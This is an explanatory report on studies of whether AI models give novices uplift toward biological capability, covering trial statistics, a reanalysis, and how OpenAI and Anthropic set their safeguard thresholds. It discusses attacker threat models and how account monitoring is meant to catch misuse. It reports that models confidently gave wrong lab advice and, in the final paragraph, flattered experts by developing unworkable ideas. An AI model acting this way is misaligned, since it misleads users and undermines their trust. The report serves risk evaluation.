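While preparing this study, the researchers gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could see the bench through a camera and talk to them, expecting beginners to find this easier than text. The volunteers found it distracting and mostly relied on the written answers. Some disliked its voice or said it interrupted with too many questions, and some had trouble getting the camera to show their workspace. It also repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The commentary *Press the Red Button, Dave* points out that a confident mistake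 like this can waste hours and tempt a novice to improvise unsafely.

The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to solve the problem, but users then complained that its long answers slowed them down. The failure is informative because a camera above the bench is one of the more plausible ways for AI to pass on weak tacit knowledge. But this was one early product, and the researchers still expect sight and speech to be essential to a good laboratory assistant.

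### Choosing a task

The pilot's main purpose was to learn how to run such studies. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the hardest part is choosing the task, and they give five criteria in order of importance:

- Safe: neither the materials nor anything a beginner might accidentally make from them is hazardous.
- Resolving: very few people, or none, can complete the task without AI, which leaves room for AI to make a difference.
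- Representative: the task and the equipment resemble what the attacker in the threat model would use.
- Segmented: people who fail one part can still attempt the next.
- Objective: success depends on a measurement, with as little as possible left to an observer's opinion.

The researchers' own task did badly on the second criterion, because most of the control group eventually completed it, though with help. The task also shows why segments matter. Eight of the nine failed attempts ended on the second day, and everyone who reached the third day passed it. If the researchers had given the people who failed a ready-made sample, they could have found out whether those people would have passed the third day too.

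To make a task better at detecting a difference between the groups, the researchers suggest limiting the time, leaving out some ingredients or mislabelling samples. These obstacles could make the task less representative unless a real attacker would face them too. A task can also be too hard. If nobody succeeds without AI, and AI helps only a little, hardly anyone in either group will succeed and the trial will provide little evidence about the difference. Hong and colleagues came close to this with their main result.

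### Eight weeks with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from late June to late August 2025. They accepted only people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Participants came to 39 sessions of four hours each and were not supposed to study the tasks at home. They all had four hours of training in how to use LLMs before they were randomly assigned to work with or without them.

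The 76 people in the control group could search the web, watch videos and read discussion forums, but could not post questions or send messages. Filters blocked chatbots and AI summaries. Four people later admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The 77 people in the LLM group had the same resources plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some requests. GPT-5 came out during the trial, and the LLM group had it for about the last two weeks.

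For each task, participants had a goal and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, so they had to work out what to ask for as well as what to do. They could try as often as they liked. The first task, measuring small volumes of liquid, was a warm-up. Three core tasks followed: keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The fifth task was measuring an amount of RNA. The main outcome, registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks.

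To keep the judging blind, two coordinators who did no judging collected the samples and mixed the two groups' samples together. The judges decided success mostly by comparing instrument readings with fixed thresholds, which is much more objective than marking a written plan. Each task also had a milestone, a lower standard that gave credit for partial progress.

The researchers lowered the threshold for producing the virus after the trial ended, because they had supplied too little material for participants to reach the original threshold. They made this change before they knew who was in which group, so it is unlikely to have favoured either. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, which had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design. Kathleen Vogel, who had studied why published virology is hard to repeat, was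 also on the board.

### What they found

Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with LLMs more than doubling the chance of success or reducing it by three quarters. The table shows success rates for the individual tasks, taken from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial.

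| Task | With LLMs | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The rates don't reliably rank the tasks by difficulty, because some tasks became available later than others. For example, participants could not try to produce the virus until they had succeeded at cell culture.

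Cell culture came closest to showing a clear effect, with 68.8% of the LLM group succeeding compared with 55.3% of the control group. If LLMs made no difference, a gap this large in their favour would occur about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a difference that is significant at the usual 5% threshold. But Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks, and they used a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit and so makes significance easier to reach. The LLM group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. That average counts people who never succeeded as taking the whole trial, so it reflects the higher success rate as well as any gain in speed.

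The core tasks also give a real example of how multiplying average success rates can underestimate the share of people who finish. Producing the virus required cell culture, so anyone who succeeded at the virus and DNA tasks had completed all the core tasks. In the control group, multiplying the success rates for those two tasks predicts that 2.2% of people would complete both, but 6.6% did.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which accounted for differences in people's skill and assumed that the tasks had something in common. They estimated that LLMs raised the success rate 1.4-fold for a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. For the three core tasks together, they estimated a 1.3-fold gain, although the observed success rate was slightly lower with LLMs. The estimate was positive because the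 model used data from tasks where the LLM group had done better. That is reasonable if LLMs help with all these tasks in roughly the same way, but five tasks are too few to test this assumption well. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

They then divided the last four tasks into 22 steps to see how far each person got. A larger share of the LLM group completed each step, except the final step of assembling DNA. (The summary by Active Site gives 16 out of 17 steps, apparently because it divides the tasks differently.) This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches step five has also passed the first four, so a few good participants can put their group ahead at every step. A separate model avoids this problem by using only the furthest step each person reached. It gave a probability of 81% to 96%,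 depending on the task, that people with LLMs got further.

The count also depends on how the researchers defined the steps. Ten people in each group reached the registered milestone for producing the virus, which was not one of the 22 steps. Overall, the evidence favours a small benefit, mostly in getting started and making partial progress, but it does not show that LLMs enabled anyone to finish the core tasks.

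### What the trial reveals about tacit knowledge

The success rate in cell culture without AI may be the most important figure for the debate about tacit knowledge. People usually learn to keep cells free of contamination, and to judge their health by eye, from someone who already knows how. Yet 55% of the control group managed it with no teacher and no chatbot. Hong and colleagues write that this was much higher than anticipated and that it challenges the assumption that the task depends on a mentor. (Their own sample-size calculation had assumed 53%, so the people who were surprised must have been others.)

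The result fits SecureBio's view that beginners can learn basic manual technique in weeks without supervision. Many of them needed most of the trial to do so, though, since half of the control group had still not succeeded after six weeks. The participants were working on other tasks at the same time.

The two groups of beginners also scored above average on a test of non-verbal reasoning, with means of 114 and 115 against a population average of 100. People with higher scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture. Prior biology experience made no detectable difference, but nobody in the trial had much of it. For a bright newcomer, reasoning ability may therefore matter more than a little lab experience.

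Both groups rated YouTube most helpful, but this is weaker evidence against chatbots than it seems. The control group had no chatbots to vote for, and the LLM group split its votes among several. YouTube beat each LLM separately, but not necessarily all of them combined. People in the LLM group spent more time with LLMs than on any single website.

Between the second week and the eighth, people with LLMs became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without LLMs became more convinced that the models would have helped. The two groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so the LLM users were probably not just tired of the work. The models seem to have been less useful in practice than people without them expected.

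Participants' total LLM use varied from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process), but neither the amount of text nor the number of images they uploaded clearly predicted success at cell culture. This is only weak evidence that more help from AI would make no difference, because the interval for the effect of heavier use runs from a moderate reduction in the odds of success to a near-tripling. Participants also chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. To test whether heavier use helps, researchers would have to vary it at random, for example by giving only some participants extra training.

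### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power on the assumption that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. Their estimate for cell culture in the control group was almost exactly right, but the actual success rates for the other two core tasks were less than a third of what they had assumed. Experts and professional forecasters had also expected more successes and a larger effect.

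So few people succeeded that the trial was likely to detect only a very large effect. Five people in the control group completed the core tasks, so 13 in the LLM group would have had to complete them for the difference to be statistically significant. The researchers estimated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

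A standard formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% threshold, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. If AI doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the part in square brackets would be 0.176 and the difference between the rates would be 0.066, so n would be about 317. The table applies the formula to this and other cases.

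| Effect to detect | Without AI | With AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect the planners assumed | 18.8% | 40.4% | 66 |
| A tripling of the observed rate | 6.6% | 19.8% | 99 |
| A doubling of the observed rate | 6.6% | 13.2% | 317 |
| A 1.4-fold increase in the observed rate | 6.6% | 9.2% | About 1,640 |
| The difference seen in cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | About 200 |

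The formula is only approximate when successes are this rare, but the pattern is reliable. Detecting a gain as small as the pooled estimate on the main outcome would take more than 3,200 participants in total. Researchers would do much better to choose a task that a moderate share of beginners can complete, or to give participants more time. This is the practical objection to requiring a task that nobody in the control group can do.

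### What the trial leaves out

Hong and colleagues made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials and by separating the tasks, so participants never had to use the result of one in the next. They also simplified some tasks, especially assembling DNA. Completing all three core tasks therefore did not show that a participant could carry out a complete project, let alone set up a laboratory for it.

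In other ways the trial was harder than real life. Participants had 156 hours in total, couldn't ask another person for advice and had to go home at the end of each session. Someone determined to succeed might work for a year, or find a friend with a biology degree. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol, but a committed attacker would have a stronger motive.

Most of these features affect both groups, so they change the success rates more than the difference between the groups, but they can change the difference too. AI might be particularly useful for finding suppliers or planning how the stages fit together, and the trial would not have measured that help. More time could increase the benefit of AI if participants learned to use it better, or reduce it if the control group caught up.

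The choice of models matters most for anyone using the result today, because participants mainly used models from the first half of 2025, and models have since improved considerably on written tests of troubleshooting. Wrong advice from the models was also part of the problem. People with LLMs first requested materials for the DNA task sooner than the control group, but were no quicker to request the right ones. A later re-coding of that task examined how far bad advice was to blame. A newer model that made fewer such mistakes might help more, even if users had no better manual skills.

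### Should researchers aim for statistical power?

Romero-Severson and colleagues think that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies. They argue that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and that a single verdict on whether AI helped is less useful than a detailed record of how it changed what people did. They recommend watching participants closely and recording each kind of mistake. For example, they could not have discovered the imaginary red button in their own work from a table of passes and failures.

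The researchers want larger studies and suggest a rule of thumb for the size of the AI group. If a dedicated attacker would have a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, the group should have at least 100 people, because the researchers want to detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. But an attacker's chance of giving up is different from a beginner's chance of success. Even if both were 1%, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of containing a success. Raising that to 95% would take about 300 people. A single success in the AI group also wouldn't show that AI had caused it.

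The main weakness of description alone is that it has no comparison group. An observer may see people with AI waste an afternoon on bad advice, but people without AI waste afternoons too. Only a comparison between groups shows which loses more time, and if the groups are small, the result mostly reflects who happened to be in them. Recruiting more people reduces the effect of these individual differences.

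A co-author on Hong and colleagues' trial, writing for METR (2026), argues for large randomised trials about every six months, to check whether the benchmarks developers use between trials are still a good guide. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with the co-author's estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. At the same cost per person, a trial with 317 people in each group would cost nearly $8 million, though it might be cheaper because designing the tasks costs the same however many people take part. The co-author thinks finding people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. This trial took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while participants were at work.

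The co-author also suggests a continuous trial, in which researchers keep recruiting participants as new models come out. This would reduce the delay, but results for different models would come from different months, so each model would need its own control group from the same period.

Hong and colleagues used some of both approaches. They compared randomised groups, but also kept chat logs and recorded each person's progress step by step. Most of the evidence of a benefit came from these records. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose a similar long-term approach, in which researchers would run one or more large trials, identify exactly where AI helps, and turn those moments into video, sound and text for testing later models without recruiting anyone. Such a test would be fast, but it could miss kinds of help that no earlier model had offered.

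### The British studies and the newest models

The UK AI Security Institute has also studied novices in the laboratory but has published almost no details. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, mentions internal studies in which novices with an LLM could succeed at hard wet-lab tasks. It does not describe the tasks or give the number of participants or a control group's result. Without a control group's result, success with an LLM is not evidence of uplift, since novices may succeed without one, as more than half of Hong and colleagues' control group did at cell culture.

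The institute also found that people who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed, whereas Hong and colleagues found no clear link. The two results may not conflict, because people who are making progress have more to ask about, which would make heavy use look helpful, while people who are stuck also ask more, which would make it look useless. Either pattern could appear whether or not the model's advice was good. The British participants may also have had better models or different tasks, but the published account doesn't give enough detail to tell.

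The institute reported that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task (interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with people who used only the internet. It did not publish the control group's success rate, so the change in success rate can't be calculated. If 10% of the control group had succeeded, about 34% of those with AI would have, and if 50% had, about 82% would have. The institute confirmed in a laboratory that some AI-generated protocols could work, but that does not show that the non-experts could have carried them out.

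The institute has also tested models with questions that imitate a novice asking for help, including photographs of failed experiments. In mid-2025, a model did better than human experts on these questions for the first time. They are closer to what a beginner might ask than most benchmark questions, but the institute still chose the photographs and wrote the text.

As of October 2026, nobody has published a laboratory trial of novices using a model released in 2026, so the best laboratory evidence comes from models more than a year old. That evidence is a useful baseline for later trials, but it can't establish how much current models help. Active Site has said it intends to repeat its trial and would like to extend the method to people with more training, such as doctoral students.

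There is also no public trial in which people use AI to design an experiment and someone else carries it out. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary by a researcher at the University of Virginia, identifies this as the next important experiment. It contrasts Hong and colleagues' modest result with the large gains that Zhang and colleagues found in on-screen tasks, and infers that the cognitive obstacles are falling faster than the physical ones. If trained staff or a robotic laboratory did the physical work, the beginner's lack of manual skill would matter much less. But planning and physical work are not fully separate, since Hong and colleagues' participants also had trouble choosing the right materials. A trial would have to measure whether the novice's instructions were good enough for someone else to follow, and whether the people or company receiving them would notice a dangerous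 request.

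## Telling bad advice from unskilled hands

Of the 77 people who had LLMs in Active Site's 2025 trial, 12 completed the DNA-assembly task. Some of the other 65 may have lacked skill at the bench, while others may have had wrong advice from a model, asked it a poor question or run out of time. Only failures caused by a lack of skill directly support the tacit-knowledge explanation, and we can't tell from the pass rate alone how common those were.

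The distinction matters for forecasts because a new model might stop giving bad advice but can't give its user years of practice. Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, report that some people thought the trial's main result confirmed the role of tacit knowledge, while others thought it showed only that mid-2025 models weren't good enough. In November 2026 the team published a reanalysis of the trial's records that is relevant to this disagreement.

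### From what people ordered to what they used

Participants in the DNA task had to join ready-made pieces of DNA into two specified products. They had the sequences of 17 pieces and of both products, and had to work out which pieces to combine, and by what method, before starting laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues focused on this choice because a wrong one ruins everything that follows, an LLM should be able to get it right if the user supplies enough context, and the participants' notebooks show what they did.

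The team used the study's metadata to reconstruct what each participant did and when, and read participants' conversations with the models alongside the laboratory notebooks.

Hong and colleagues, who ran the trial, recorded whether people requested the correct materials. By that measure, 56 of the 60 people with LLMs who requested anything succeeded. But many of them were counted as correct even though they had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones.

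Rodriguez and colleagues instead looked at what each person used in their last attempt. They found that 27 people had used the wrong pieces, including the four the trial team had already counted as wrong. Another four had used the right pieces but the wrong method. The table shows how this changes the results for all 77 people.

| What happened | First coding | Re-coding |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
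| Chose the wrong pieces | 4 | 27 |
| Chose the right pieces but the wrong method | Not counted | 4 |
| Chose correctly but did not succeed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

On the first coding, 12 of the 56 people who chose correctly succeeded at the handwork (21%). On the second, 12 of 29 did (41%). Failures after a correct choice made up 44 of the 65 failures on the first coding and 17 of 65 on the second. Laboratory skill looks like the main obstacle on the first coding, but on the second, more people failed at the choice, which they could have made on a computer, than at the handwork.

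Even the remaining 17 did not necessarily lack manual skill. Success required making both products without errors, while the task's milestone required only one product with at most ten errors. Of the 22 people with LLMs who reached the milestone, ten did not complete the task. If all ten were among the 17, only seven people chose correctly but failed to reach the milestone.

The LLM group lost its lead after this milestone. Of the 22 people with LLMs who reached it, 12 went on to succeed, compared with 14 of the 18 in the internet-only group. Chance could easily explain a difference of that size, so it would be a mistake to build a theory on it.

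It is harder to tell why the other 17 people never requested materials. Thirteen people in the LLM group left early or missed too many sessions, and participants could choose which tasks to work on. Some of the 17 may hardly have tried the DNA task, while others may have tried but failed to work out what to request.

### How far to trust the 41%

Rodriguez and colleagues say only that success at the hands-on work "could be as high as 41%". They acknowledge that people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. The estimate comes from just 29 people, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 26% to 59%.

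A more serious problem is that people who chose correctly may have been more able overall. In the same trial, people with higher reasoning scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the participants are strong and half are weak. Strong participants have an 80% chance of choosing correctly and, with the right pieces and method, a 50% chance of succeeding at the handwork. Weak participants have a 20% chance of choosing correctly and a 10% chance of succeeding at the handwork. Among those who choose correctly, 42% then succeed at the handwork, but if everyone had the right pieces and method, only 30% would.

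This affects how much correct advice could have helped. Thirty-one people used the wrong pieces or method. If correct advice had corrected their choice and they had then done as well as the other 29, about 13 more people would have succeeded, raising the group's success rate from 16% to 32%. In the invented example, people who choose wrongly would succeed at the handwork only 18% of the time, so the group's rate would rise to about 23%. The internet-only control group's rate was 18%, so fixing this one decision might have produced anything from a small benefit to a success rate about 1.75 times the control group's.

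Scoring only the last attempt could also mislead in both directions. Someone might choose the right pieces, do the handwork badly, wrongly blame the choice and switch to other pieces. The re-coding would count that person as having chosen wrongly. Someone else might find the right pieces only in the final days, run out of time and be counted as a failure at the bench. Scoring every attempt would help with both problems and should be manageable, since people who succeeded at this task took a median of two attempts.

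The new counts cover only people with LLMs, and the internet-only group needs to be counted the same way. Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but that measure turned out to be too generous. The table shows how much the interpretation could depend on the missing internet-only count. The figures in the first column are invented, while those in the second are based on 14 real successes.

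| Internet-only participants who chose correctly | Success at the handwork | What it would suggest about the LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 76 | 70% | They helped people choose, but their users then did worse at the bench |
| 29 of 76 | 48% | They were about as good as searching for this choice |
| 40 of 76 | 35% | They led people astray |

In the first case, the lack of overall benefit would be due more to bench work than to the advice, despite the LLM group's many wrong choices. So the re-coded numbers explain why many people with LLMs failed, but not yet why the LLM group did no better than the group without LLMs.

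### Bad advice or a bad question?

A person who makes a wrong choice may have received wrong advice, ignored a correct answer, or never asked. The transcripts suggest the models were often at fault. Hong and colleagues found that people could get step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but models frequently gave them incorrect sequences and materials for the DNA task. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

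Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than 2026 models do, which makes it difficult to separate bad advice from bad questions. If a beginner asks which pieces to use but forgets to include the sequences, one model may ask for them, while another may guess and send the beginner to the bench with the wrong pieces.

Researchers could partly separate the effect of a poor question from the model's own limits by asking the old model each question again, once in the beginner's words and once as an expert would ask it. If the model is right only when the expert asks, the wording was at least part of the problem. If it is wrong both times, better prompting would probably not have helped. Asking a newer model the beginner's version would then show whether that model can make up for a poor question. Each version needs several runs, because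 a model can answer the same prompt differently.

A failure that follows bad advice can also reflect a lack of skill. Someone with experience might have noticed that the proposed pieces would not fit together, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objected to AI advice because a user without a grounding in the field can't tell good from bad. Suppose a model is wrong half the time and a beginner catches 10% of its mistakes. The beginner will go ahead with a wrong plan 45% of the time. An experienced user who catches 80% of the mistakes will do so 10% of the time, and a beginner with a better model that is wrong 10% of the time will do so 9% of the time. Better judgement and a better model reduce the problem about equally, so it makes little sense to ask whether bad advice or lack of skill was the real cause.

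Participants in the trial could discover their mistakes by submitting what they had made for sequencing, which returned results within a day. But they first had to make something to submit, and then work out whether a bad result came from the plan or from how they had carried it out. SecureBio ranks diagnosing unfamiliar failures among the slowest skills to learn.

The reanalysis therefore weakens the version of the tacit-knowledge explanation in which most people failed at this task because they lacked manual skill. It is compatible with another version, in which beginners failed because they lacked the judgement to recognise a bad plan. The second version is less reassuring about future models, because a model that gives good plans reduces the need for that judgement.

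### Putting old questions to new models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made. They suggest that future trials with more advanced models could find greater uplift. That seems plausible, but better answers to old questions don't establish that people would get better results in the laboratory.

A correct answer helps only if the user accepts it. Zhang and colleagues' novices often scored lower than the best model did alone, and a beginner at the bench may likewise reject a correct answer after watching a video that recommends something else. A beginner who chooses correctly still has to do the handwork, and most of the 29 people who chose correctly in 2025 did not fully succeed at it.

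Replaying a whole conversation is harder than replaying its first question, because each later message from the person depends on the old model's replies. If the replay includes those replies, the new model may have to recover from mistakes it wouldn't have made. Without them, the person's next question may make no sense.

If researchers replay only the questions that the old models got wrong, some of a newer model's apparent improvement will come from that selection. Even the old models would probably get some of those questions right on a second try. A fairer sample would also include questions that the old models answered correctly, since a new model may get some of them wrong.

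A replay can also underestimate a newer model. Like the written tests, it gives little or no credit for asking the user a follow-up question. It also misses unprompted help, such as suggesting a simple check before the beginner uses up the materials.

### A trial that could separate the causes

The proposed design below adapts the experiment suggested earlier for testing claims about tacit knowledge. Beginners attempt a harmless task with several steps. The experiment randomly assigns them to four groups, all with internet access. The first group has nothing else, the second has correct written instructions for that laboratory, and the third has an AI system. The fourth has a human coach, who can watch, demonstrate and correct but can't touch the participant's samples.

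Judges score every step twice. Before starting a step, participants write down which materials and method they will use, and the judges score that decision. After the step, the judges measure the result to score the execution. Writing decisions down may make participants think more carefully, but it should affect all groups similarly.

In a randomly chosen half of each group, staff correct any wrong decision before the person carries it out. This correction is the trial's most important feature because it shows how people who chose wrongly perform at the bench, which the 2025 records can't show. The other half follow their own decisions, so the trial also gives a realistic success rate for the whole task.

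The table below shows invented trial results for a single step. The last column assumes that people who decide correctly are no better or worse at the handwork than anyone else.

| Group | Correct decision | Good execution after a correct decision | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 95% | 40% | 38% |
| AI | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Human coach | 95% | 70% | 67% |

If the AI system's users had made decisions as good as those of the people with written instructions, 38% of them would have succeeded instead of 20%. The coach adds another 29 points through better execution, which is a rough measure of what people could not get from correct text. Some of that gain might come from encouragement, so the trial could add a comparison group with the untrained but well-read companion described earlier.

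Other results would point to other explanations.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| People with AI decide worse than those with written instructions, but execute as well once staff correct them | Wrong advice or poor questions |
| People with AI decide as well as those with a coach, but execute worse | Missing hands-on skill |
| People with AI execute better than those with written instructions | The model's troubleshooting is improving their handwork |
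| People in every group run out of time, but most succeed when they have longer | Too little time |
| People with a coach do no better than those with written instructions | Tacit knowledge is not much of a barrier to this task |

The first result would not show whether the model or the user was at fault. To find out, experts would have to read the transcripts, check whether each participant followed the advice, and reword the poorly worded questions and ask the same model again. To test whether participants failed for lack of time, the researchers could record who had succeeded by a fixed deadline and then let everyone continue.

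A coach in the room may give better advice than a chatbot and can also show people what to do. To separate these effects, a fifth group could consult the same coach through a chat window, using only text and photographs. If this group did as well as the one with the coach in the room, text and photographs would be enough, and the limiting factor would be the AI system's advice. If it did much worse, the benefit of having the coach in the room would come mostly from demonstration or from having someone watch.

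The main drawback is the number of participants needed. By the formula used for the laboratory trials, detecting a difference between 20% and 38% takes about 96 people in each group. Because staff would correct the decisions of half the participants, each group would need about 190 people to leave enough uncorrected. Four groups would cost more than $9 million at the 2025 trial's cost per person, but that trial lasted eight weeks and covered five tasks, so a trial of one short task should be much cheaper. Researchers could start by scoring every attempt in both groups' notebooks from 2025, which would need no new volunteers.

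## How developers and governments use the results

To decide whether to release a model, a company needs a threshold for how capable a model has to be before it requires stricter safeguards, and some idea of what evidence to accept, as well as test results. Someone also has to bear the burden of proof, either to show that the model is dangerous before the safeguards go on or to show that it isn't before they come off.

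Active Site's laboratory trial shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Its main result was compatible with LLMs cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Given this result, a company whose threshold is a doubling would add safeguards if its rule were to add them unless a trial had ruled out a doubling, but not if it required a trial to demonstrate one first. "We cannot rule it out" is therefore a much weaker claim than "we have shown it", and someone could honestly make the weaker claim whether they thought the chance of danger was 1% or 60%.

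The burden of proof also affects which trials companies want to pay for. Small trials rarely prove that a model is safe or that it is dangerous, so a company has a reason to fund a larger trial if it must show its model is safe, but not if it can wait for others to show danger.

### OpenAI's "High" level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. A model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must stop developing it until it specifies what safeguards would be adequate.

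OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which would exclude some of the people in the novice trials. It compares each model with the tools available in 2021, so that a new model doesn't look harmless because it is only slightly better than the last. But OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, judges that it adds little risk, and stays more protective than the other developer.

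OpenAI runs automated tests on every model, with threshold scores set in advance, and can then order "deep dives", which can include wet-lab studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. No single score determines the decision. That is sensible given how imperfect the tests are, but it makes it hard for outsiders to check whether OpenAI has followed its own rules.

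OpenAI first applied the High biological level in July 2025, to ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and operate software. The company wrote in the system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the level as a precaution because earlier models were already close to the threshold, and several small improvements could together cross it even if none looked important alone.

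Tests of tacit knowledge were part of the evidence, but scores on them had barely changed. Earlier models had also beaten the 80th-percentile expert on the set OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific, and ChatGPT Agent did no better than its predecessors at virology troubleshooting. Its clearest gains were in searching. SecureBio gave it ten questions that required a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Scores for weak tacit knowledge were already high, so the improvement that changed the decision seems to have been largely in finding explicit knowledge.

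OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to use the model for three to five hours each. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers from other disciplines who already had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced people would still need practical skill and critical judgement, and the model made mistakes that could set back even a semi-experienced user by months. OpenAI published these reservations but still treated the model as High. The need for laboratory skill was presumably one reason OpenAI lacked definitive evidence, but it did not lead the company to choose a lower level.

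An OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* called the precautionary classification a best practice for other developers.

Skill matters in the design of the safeguards. OpenAI expects an attacker to need the model's help repeatedly over weeks or months, which gives its monitoring software and human reviewers time to notice and ban the account. A skill barrier that only slows an attacker down is therefore still useful if someone is monitoring the account. The safeguards concentrate on steps that an attacker must complete and where AI's help is central. This is a good way to decide what to block, but it doesn't estimate an attacker's chances, because it leaves out steps that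 depend entirely on manual skill.

In August 2025 OpenAI's *GPT-5* card used almost the same precautionary wording. That month, however, the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, did not reach High, even in a version OpenAI had specially trained on biological risk. OpenAI added that existing open models nearly matched that version on most of the tests. A mistake about an open model would be harder to correct, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Yet the evidence consisted of question sets and outside experts' testing, with no laboratory trial.

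OpenAI tracks nuclear weapons less closely than biological ones, partly because the necessary information and expertise are substantial and classified, and partly because fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes access to laboratories and materials as a barrier that remains in biology but is "not absolute".

### Anthropic's levels

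Anthropic made a similar precautionary decision two months before OpenAI. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company was "unable to rule out" that the model gave the kind of help that required AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards. It released the model under those safeguards. The evidence included planning trials, virology questions and experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model. The summary lists no hands-on laboratory trial. Without one, Anthropic had no measurement of how much a lack of skill would hold a novice back, so it had no good reason to be reassured by that barrier.

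In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, describes a shift from ruling thresholds in or out to assessing overall risk. Anthropic now refers to two levels of capability. CB-1 concerns helping people with basic technical backgrounds with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns new weapons and the specialised expertise they require.

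Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card, from June, treated the model as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not reached CB-2. Anthropic called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5, the same model without the extra safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 also treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not.

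Anthropic seems to have applied a different burden of proof to each level. It acted at the lower level because it could not rule out the danger, but it judged the upper level, CB-2, on the balance of the evidence and admitted that the call was close. If it had required itself to rule out CB-2, a "much less clear" judgement would have been hard to count as a pass.

Treating CB-1 as reached also changes which evidence matters. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the finding for Claude Mythos 5.1, explains that Anthropic now tests mainly whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up. Another laboratory trial of beginners would therefore matter less to Anthropic's classification, although it could show whether the CB-1 precaution was justified. At the upper level, the relevant tacit knowledge is expert judgement, such as knowing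 when to abandon an idea. Hindustan Times reports that when experts suggested an unworkable idea, Anthropic's models often encouraged them and developed it instead of advising them to try something else.

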